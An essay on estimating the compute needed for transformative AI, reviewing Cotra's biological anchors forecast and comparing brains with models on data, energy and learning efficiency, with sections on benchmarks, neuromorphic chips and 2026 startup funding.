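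Biology doesn't show how much computation engineers will need to build a mind, because the brain shows only how much one design uses. Yudkowsky thought a builder who understood thinking well could manage with less than the brain uses, while one who understood nothing might need something like evolution. He thought people who took the evolutionary estimate seriously were drawn to it mainly because it didn't require them to know how to design a mind.

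Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, had already conceded much of this in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agrees that nobody is likely to build transformative AI by brute trial and error in the way Cotra's calculations suppose, and that a lack of data or suitable training tasks may cause delays even when computing power is plentiful. He uses her numbers to bound the timeline instead. If companies could afford the most expensive training runs anyone can imagine needing by 2060, he argues, somebody would probably have succeeded by that route or found a cheaper one. He put the chance of transformative AI at 10 percent or more by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two in three by 2100.

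This is a good answer to the objection that engineers will use some other method, since a cheaper method would only make the date earlier. It works less well against Yudkowsky's other doubt, that the expensive method might not work. He suspected that the GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain and trained by the methods of the time, would level off not far beyond GPT-3. If so, knowing when people could afford the run would put no upper limit on the date. Later models have gone far past GPT-3 using close relatives of the same architecture, so this doubt looks much weaker now than in 2021. But their developers also changed the training a good deal, so nobody has tested the exact combination he described.

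A bound of this kind also suggests only when AI should have arrived by, not how early it might come.

### What happened to the forecast

In 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He thinks she was right that AI would improve mainly through larger training runs and better use of them, but that her date in the 2050s no longer looks plausible. (He gives her evolution anchor as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, though her own report has 10⁴¹.)

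Most of the error came from underestimating the growth of effective compute, which is actual training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms. Cotra's assumptions implied that effective compute would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7 a year. Actual compute contributed a factor of 3.6 and better algorithms a factor of 3.0, where she had expected about 1.3. Alexander takes his figures from John Crox's comparison of earlier forecasts with data from Epoch AI.

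The time required depends heavily on the yearly growth rate. Alexander puts the gap from GPT-3 at about twelve orders of magnitude, which would take 22 years to close at growth of 3.6 times a year and 12 years at 10.7 times. The choice of anchor mattered less than people expected, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancelled out and left the average near the medium horizon.

Cotra had warned that she'd spent the least time on algorithmic progress. Her main source was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that by 2019 researchers could match a famous 2012 image classifier with one forty-fourth of the training compute, a halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, since researchers can't directly tune a system that doesn't exist yet. But Hernandez and Brown had noted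 that their method counts savings only on tasks machines can already do and misses the advances that make new abilities possible, which is a reason to lean towards faster progress.

Alexander also argues that the short horizon is now ruled out, because AI systems can do tasks that take people hours and still aren't fully general. But he seems to confuse Cotra's horizon, the time between feedback signals in training, with the length of the tasks a finished model can complete, which is what the tests he cites measure. A model that learned mostly from short-horizon feedback may be able to do long tasks.

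The evidence on Alexander's larger disagreement with Yudkowsky is mixed. Yudkowsky expected a new paradigm to make calculations like Cotra's irrelevant. Alexander doesn't think one has arrived, though models that reason at length before answering come closest. But Yudkowsky also argued that AI would come before the 2050s, either because existing methods succeeded early or because people found better ones, and that now looks like the better forecast.

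If algorithms became three times more efficient every year from 2020, a training run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 10³⁰ FLOP at Cotra's 2020 efficiency. That is a hundred times her lifetime median and a tenth of her short-horizon median.

### How much computation design has saved

The threefold figure is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates that range from 1.1 to 300 times a year. It gives a best guess of about 10, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Researchers usually make these estimates by comparing the compute used by older and newer models with similar scores, but nobody outside the companies knows exactly how much compute most of those models used.

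Experiments can show more directly which improvements helped. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of this gain, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without the best-known improvements. Together, the improvements they tested made training 7.9 times more efficient. This is less than the 21.7 times they would have got by multiplying the separate gains, because the improvements' effects partly overlap. Including other people's estimates for better data and a few other changes still gave a total gain of less than 100 times.

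They then trained models of different sizes. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, so an experiment on small models misses most of it.

Extending these trends to the training budgets of 2023 gives a roughly 3,360-fold saving. The switch from LSTMs to an early form of transformer accounts for a factor of 352. A better balance between network size and data accounts for another factor of 3.7, since developers had been making networks too large for the amount of text they trained on. All the other improvements together contribute a factor of 2.6. Measured in orders of magnitude, the first two changes produced 88 percent of the saving.

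The extrapolation is long, because the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP and the compute budgets of 2023 were about 100,000 times larger. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers have put far less effort into tuning large LSTMs than into tuning transformers. But if they are roughly right, most of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of inventions came from one, the transformer, which became more valuable as companies spent more on computing.

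Better data probably explains much of the rest. In September 2026 Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han compared older and newer versions of both models and training text in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, and found that most of the improvement since 2019 came from the text. Some of this saving only moves the computation elsewhere. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from a larger one called BERT. It kept 97 percent of BERT's ability with 3 percent of the training compute, but somebody had to train BERT first. Human writing saves compute in a similar way, because the thinking behind it used none of the developers' FLOP.

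Other evidence suggests that computing power has mattered more than design for the best models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Improvements shared across the field made training about 7.5 times more efficient in that period, which is at least as fast as the rate Alexander uses. They still attribute 80 to 90 percent of the top models' performance to compute. They may overstate this, because they say compute grew nearly 5,000-fold between the best model of 2023, Llama 2 70B, and GPT-4.5. Llama 2's published size and data imply about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates 6.4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4.5, so the growth was probably closer to 80-fold, which is still well above the 7.5-fold gain in efficiency.

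The training method matters as well as the amount of compute. According to the news site Transformer, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less pretraining compute than its predecessor and relied more on other kinds of training.

All these reductions in computation are modest compared with the gap between Cotra's anchors. Seventeen orders of magnitude separate one lifetime of thinking from the whole of evolution, and a decade of better algorithms covered at most about four of them. Engineers avoided most of evolution's computation in another way, by starting with gradient descent, networks designed by people and an enormous supply of human writing.

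If the best algorithms help only in large training runs, progress in design could slow when spending on computers does. Researchers might miss an advance as important as the transformer, because it could look no better than existing algorithms in a small experiment. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another possible explanation, which is that researchers developed algorithms that suit large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. In that case, a shortage of computing power would give them a reason to look for algorithms that need less of it.

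## What brains still do with less data and energy

Training on human writing let AI developers skip most of evolution's computation, but their models need an enormous amount of text. People learn to talk, read and work from far fewer words, with brains that run on 20 watts, and they keep learning all their lives. This is the best remaining evidence that brains have something machines lack, though some of the gaps shrink in a fair comparison.

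### A child's words and a model's

Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay by Patel, estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, that makes

2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words.

Patel puts the training text of a leading model at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Companies rarely publish the number, but Moonshot reported 15.5 trillion for Kimi K2. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an online essay that takes the opposite side, starts from similar figures of perhaps 100 million words for a child by age 12 and tens of trillions of tokens for a model. Ten trillion tokens is about 50,000 times what a person takes in by adulthood, and for 200 trillion the ratio is a million.

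These ratios exaggerate how much text a model would need to match one person. A leading model covers more law, medicine and programming than any living person knows, and does so in dozens of languages. Developers also train small models on more text than they need, because small models cost less to run. Nobody knows how much of the gap the broader knowledge and extra training explain, but together they would have to account for a factor of tens of thousands to explain all of it.

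The gap extends beyond language. Patel notes that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. He estimates that self-driving companies have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even if the teenager's first 16 years all count as practice.

### Models on a child's budget

Since 2023, a yearly contest called BabyLM has asked researchers to train language models on about as much language as a child encounters. One of its aims is to make training cheaper, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets a limit of 100 million words in one track and 10 million in another. The organisers supply a collection of mostly speech to children, children's stories, film subtitles and simple encyclopaedia articles, but entrants can use other text. Song, Qian and colleagues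 set a similar limit of 102 million words for the first Chinese contest, reported in *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026).

The competition's organisers now let a model go through its text only about ten times. In 2024 the entries that used more computation tended to score higher, partly because they reread the text more, and the organisers doubted that any child hears the same sentence hundreds of times. They don't limit computation itself, and *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) describes this as useful for studying what a model can do when only data is scarce.

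Many of the tests check which of two sentences a model rates as more probable. In BLiMP, a test of grammar, one sentence contains a mistake, such as "the dogs barks". In EWoK, a test of everyday knowledge, one sentence doesn't fit the situation. Guessing scores 50 percent on both. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists the other official tasks, which include testing whether the same words are difficult for a model and for human readers, and whether the model learns words at about the same stage as children.

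The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, scored about 86 percent on BLiMP after training on 100 million words, close to the 89 percent that individual people score, but only about 58 percent on EWoK. With 10 million words and the new limit on rereading, models do much worse. The best 2025 entry on language tasks in that track, described in *Mask and You Shall Receive* (Edman and Fraser, 2025), scored 71.4 percent on BLiMP, one point above the organisers' baseline, and 51 percent on EWoK, barely better than guessing. Edman and Fraser also question the contest's overall score, because their highest total came from a model whose training had been disrupted by a mistake.

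Liu, Jumelet and colleagues (2025), who ran the 2025 contest, found that changes to the architecture or the training task helped most. Many entrants gave the model simple text first and harder text later, but this helped less. GPT-BERT's designers trained one network both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words using the text on either side.

The amount of text a child encounters therefore seems to be nearly enough for a model to learn grammar, but too little for it to learn much about the world. Most entrants are small teams with small models, though, so the contest doesn't show the best results possible with that much text.

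### Where the gap might come from

There are four main explanations for why people need so little data. They can all be partly right, but they predict different things.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Evolution gave people a head start | People will learn much more slowly when their built-in expectations don't apply |
| Children get richer input through their senses and actions | People with fewer senses will learn less, and models will improve a great deal with pictures and practice |
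| Brains use many connections on little data | A much larger network will need much less text |
| The brain has a better learning algorithm | A new method will beat today's methods with the same data and the same starting knowledge |

Prior knowledge helps people learn new games quickly. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues redrew a simple video game so that ladders, keys and enemies no longer looked like anything familiar. People took about 2 minutes to finish the original and more than 20 to finish the redrawn version. Programs also learn new games almost as quickly as people when researchers build in ideas about objects, physics and goals. But these experiments don't separate what evolution supplied from what people had learned by adulthood.

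Patel objects that the genome is far too small to hold the contents of a trained model. That rules out inheriting as much knowledge as a language model has, but Zador's work on the genomic bottleneck shows that a short set of genetic rules can still produce a useful starting network. Patel's stronger objection is that if training on trillions of tokens merely made up for evolution, models should learn quickly afterward, and they don't. He says that adding a professional skill still takes examples from hundreds of experts, and that a model may attempt each practice problem hundreds or thousands of times.

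The senses supply more data than words do. One reader of *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* multiplied an estimate of 10⁹ bits a second by the 4 × 10⁸ seconds a person is awake while growing up, and got 4 × 10¹⁷ bits, or 50,000 terabytes. By comparison, 15 trillion tokens of text take up only about 60 terabytes. But much of this sensory data is repetitive, and Byrnes replied that more than 99 percent of it is probably visual. People born blind are about as intelligent as everyone else, so the sheer quantity of data can't be what matters. BabyLM gives weaker evidence in the same direction. Choshen and colleagues report that no entry trained with pictures has beaten their baselines, and that no entry in the track for learning by interaction beat the best text-only ones. Blind children still touch things, move about and ask questions, so learning through action may still be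 part of the explanation.

The size of the brain seems more promising, since it has about 100 trillion synapses and larger networks do learn more from each example. But there is a limit to how much this can help. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that a language model's error follows

error = *E* + *A*/*P*⁰·³⁴ + *B*/*D*⁰·²⁸

where *P* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E* is error that no model can avoid. When developers divide their computation in the best way, the *P* term is about 0.82 times as large as the *D* term. An infinitely large network would have no *P* term, so the *D* term could grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the total error. That would allow *D* to shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Patel makes the same argument and rounds the answer to ten. If the formula holds far beyond the networks it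 came from, size explains very little of a gap of 50,000.

This leaves room for a better learning algorithm, mostly by elimination. Byrnes offers a more direct argument. Nobody can take a general learning program, let it spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds and watching videos, and then turn it into a competent driver with 30 hours in a car. He says that if anyone could, the self-driving companies would have done it, because it would be far easier than what they do.

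*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that existing ideas could get close to learning from as little data as people do. One candidate is a family of programs that learn a model of their surroundings and then practise inside it. In 2021 one of these, EfficientZero, passed the typical human score on a standard set of Atari games after two hours of play. The paper gives a 60 percent chance that a much larger program of this kind could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, though it would need over a thousand times the memory of the computer in a current Tesla. Byrnes replies that imagined practice should count too, because people take in little new information while rehearsing something in their heads.

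They agree that current methods lack something, but disagree about whether supplying it will take less computation than today's systems use, as Byrnes expects, or more. Four years of BabyLM contests haven't produced a large improvement, which is mild evidence that a better algorithm is hard to find but almost no evidence that none exists.

### Twenty years of learning for a year of work

Byrnes describes a related puzzle in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. A newborn takes about 20 years to become a competent engineer, so the brain uses about 20 times as much computation to learn the job as to do it for a year. Byrnes says Karnofsky put the same ratio for AI at "several hundred million".

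The ratio for present models is much smaller than that. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as running does. A model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens that then writes 50 tokens a second for a year produces about 1.6 billion, so the ratio is

3 × 15.5 trillion / 1.6 billion ≈ 30,000.

This leaves out later training and failed experiments, but it shows that the data gap largely explains the puzzle. If the same model could learn from a child's 210 million words, the ratio would be less than one.

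Carl Shulman suggested an explanation on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Hoffmann's results imply that a network the size of a human brain should ideally get "many millions of years of education". At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, 100 trillion synapses would need 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens, which would take a person about 170 million years to hear. Animals can't study for that long because, as Kokotajlo also argued, a longer childhood is dangerous, but a developer can extend a training run by paying for more computing.

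Byrnes thinks this is partly true but doubts that it is most of the answer. He believes the brain stores much less than its number of synapses suggests, and points out that people often stop improving at a skill long before they die. He also sees little reason to expect the cortex to follow a formula fitted to transformers. Even if it did, a bigger brain could reduce the data it needs by only a factor of about eight under the formula. Shulman's argument explains why childhood is so short for such a large brain, but not why 20 years is enough. Shulman himself says that brains learn more efficiently than current models.

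If Byrnes's ratio of 20 applied to machines, and one gaming computer could run a human-level mind, anyone with a few of those computers could also train such a mind from scratch.

### The price of an answer

The brain uses 20 watts and a data centre uses hundreds of megawatts, but the data centre serves millions of people at once. A fairer comparison is the energy each uses for the same task.

In August 2025, Google reported that a typical text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, including cooling and idle machines. A brain uses that much in 43 seconds. If a person needed ten minutes to write an equally good answer, their brain would use 3.3 watt-hours, about 14 times as much as Gemini.

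Training adds to both totals. At 10¹² operations per joule, Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ training operations took about 140 million kilowatt-hours, while a brain uses about 3,500 in 20 years. The energy that trained one model could therefore have powered 40,000 brains for 20 years. But if the model answers a billion prompts a day for a year, its training adds only 0.4 watt-hours to each answer. For a person who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years, the brain's energy use in childhood is spread over 80,000 working hours, which adds 7.3 watt-hours to a ten-minute task.

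| | Running | Share of training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, ten minutes | 3.3 Wh | 7.3 Wh | 10.6 Wh |
| Model, one typical answer | 0.24 Wh | 0.4 Wh | 0.6 Wh |

These figures are rough because chips rarely reach their top efficiency during long training runs, developers abandon many experiments, and a difficult problem can take hundreds of times as much energy as a typical prompt. But even if training took ten times more energy than estimated, the model would use less than half as much as the person, so the brain has probably lost its energy advantage for ordinary writing.

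The brain compares much better with computers when each has to work alone. A kitchen robot can't share its running costs with millions of users, and it needs to see, move and learn continuously. No computer that runs on 20 watts can do all of this as well as a person or even a crow.

### Chips that wait for a spike

According to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, most of the energy in modern computing goes into moving data. Byrnes quotes an estimate by Cannell that a graphics chip of about 2022 could do roughly 1,000 operations in the time it took to fetch one byte from memory. Neuromorphic chips copy the brain's solution by keeping memory next to the circuits that use it.

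Many of them also run spiking networks, which need almost no computation for units below their firing threshold. Suppose 1,000 units each connect to 1,000 others. An ordinary network does a million multiplications at every step. If only 2 percent of the units in a spiking network fire in a step, the chip does 20,000 additions.

Spiking networks are harder to train. A tiny change in a weight usually doesn't change whether a unit fires, so the slope of the error is zero almost everywhere and gives gradient descent no direction for adjusting the weights. Researchers work around this by treating the firing threshold as a smooth curve during training. Silent units also save little energy on ordinary graphics chips.

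The measured energy savings from neuromorphic chips depend heavily on the task. In 2025 Steven Abreu and colleagues adapted a language model with 370 million parameters to Loihi 2, Intel's neuromorphic chip. In preliminary tests the model used about half as much energy as transformers of similar size on a small graphics processor, and ran up to three times faster. Later that year Elvin Hajizada and colleagues used the same chip to learn new objects one after another from video. Each update used 0.05 millijoules, compared with 281 millijoules for the best comparable method on a small graphics processor. That is a 5,600-fold saving at similar accuracy, but the chip only had to learn to tell apart features that another network had already extracted.

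So the hardware can save a lot of energy on small, continuous tasks like those an animal's brain does, but there is much less evidence that it can for large language models.

A few companies are computing with living cells. Fortune's *Two neurosurgeons raised 25 million betting brain cells can someday outcompute silicon* (2026) describes a start-up that grows neurons in a dish and uses their responses to process data. This approach might capture the brain's efficiency without anyone understanding how the brain achieves it.

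### Learning on the job

An employee who has spent six months at a company has learned which customers pay late and which forms nobody reads. A language model mostly stops learning once training ends, so it has to look such things up. Developers can train it further, but this tends to damage what it learned before unless they mix in earlier training data.

Patel argues that AI models' inefficient learning matters less than it seems for common work. A person who had to read every public program before becoming a competent programmer would never be worth training. A company can afford to train a model that way because it spreads the cost over billions of sessions. The weakness shows in jobs that keep producing problems nobody could have prepared for, which he says include software engineering. AI companies hope to automate AI research with models that still learn inefficiently, then have those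 models find a more efficient way to learn.

### Counting coffee mugs

Models still make surprising mistakes with vision, which is a very old ability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people should find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

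The questions come in groups of four close variants. To pass a group, a model must answer all four variants correctly on each of four tries, for a total of sixteen correct answers. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent of single answers right but passed only 86 percent of the groups on average. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of all wrong answers. The models most often misjudged a position, direction or path, or miscounted objects, often by just one.

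Extra reasoning did not help much on vision questions, since it is of little use to a model that has misread the picture. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its pass rate fell from 97.5 to 55.1 percent on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 69.9 to 66.8 percent on vision questions.

The results don't show that people are more reliable overall. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed and at least three of four people had solved, which favours people. Even so, individual people answered 90.8 percent of the original questions correctly, fewer than the best models did, and they didn't have to get sixteen answers right in a row. People and models differ in where they make mistakes. Before the researchers removed the questions that people found hard, people did best on vision and worst on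 mathematical and symbolic tasks, the reverse of the models' order.

The gap in vision may also be closing quickly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 74 percent of the visual groups, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 90 percent.

### Money for a different approach

Investors put large sums into closing these gaps in 2026. The clearest investment in a brain-inspired approach is Flourish, a start-up founded by the neuroscientist Thomas Reardon and the former Amazon executive Rob Williams. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) reports that the company is valued at $2.5 billion and that Bezos, Amazon's founder, supplied about a fifth of the $500 million. Flourish plans to study columns of neurons in the cortex with electron microscopes, learn how they compute with so little energy, and build software that works the same way. It also wants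 to run a continuously learning model on consumer devices, and reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years.

Flourish aims to build a system that runs on 20 to 50 watts, but has not yet shown a working system that matches its ambitions, according to Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish* (2026). The company says a server's graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as the brain to process information. That is close to the ratio between the 700 watts such a card can draw and the brain's 20, so the figure may be a poor measure of how much useful work either does with the energy.

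Another start-up, Flapping Airplanes, is worth more despite having no product. *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company raised $1 billion in October to train AI with less data and computing power. Its founders expect demand for AI to outgrow the supply of both chips and data. They have been rewriting the software that runs Nvidia's graphics chips, which doesn't require neuroscience, and one of them says that even 10 percent more performance from each chip would be extremely valuable.
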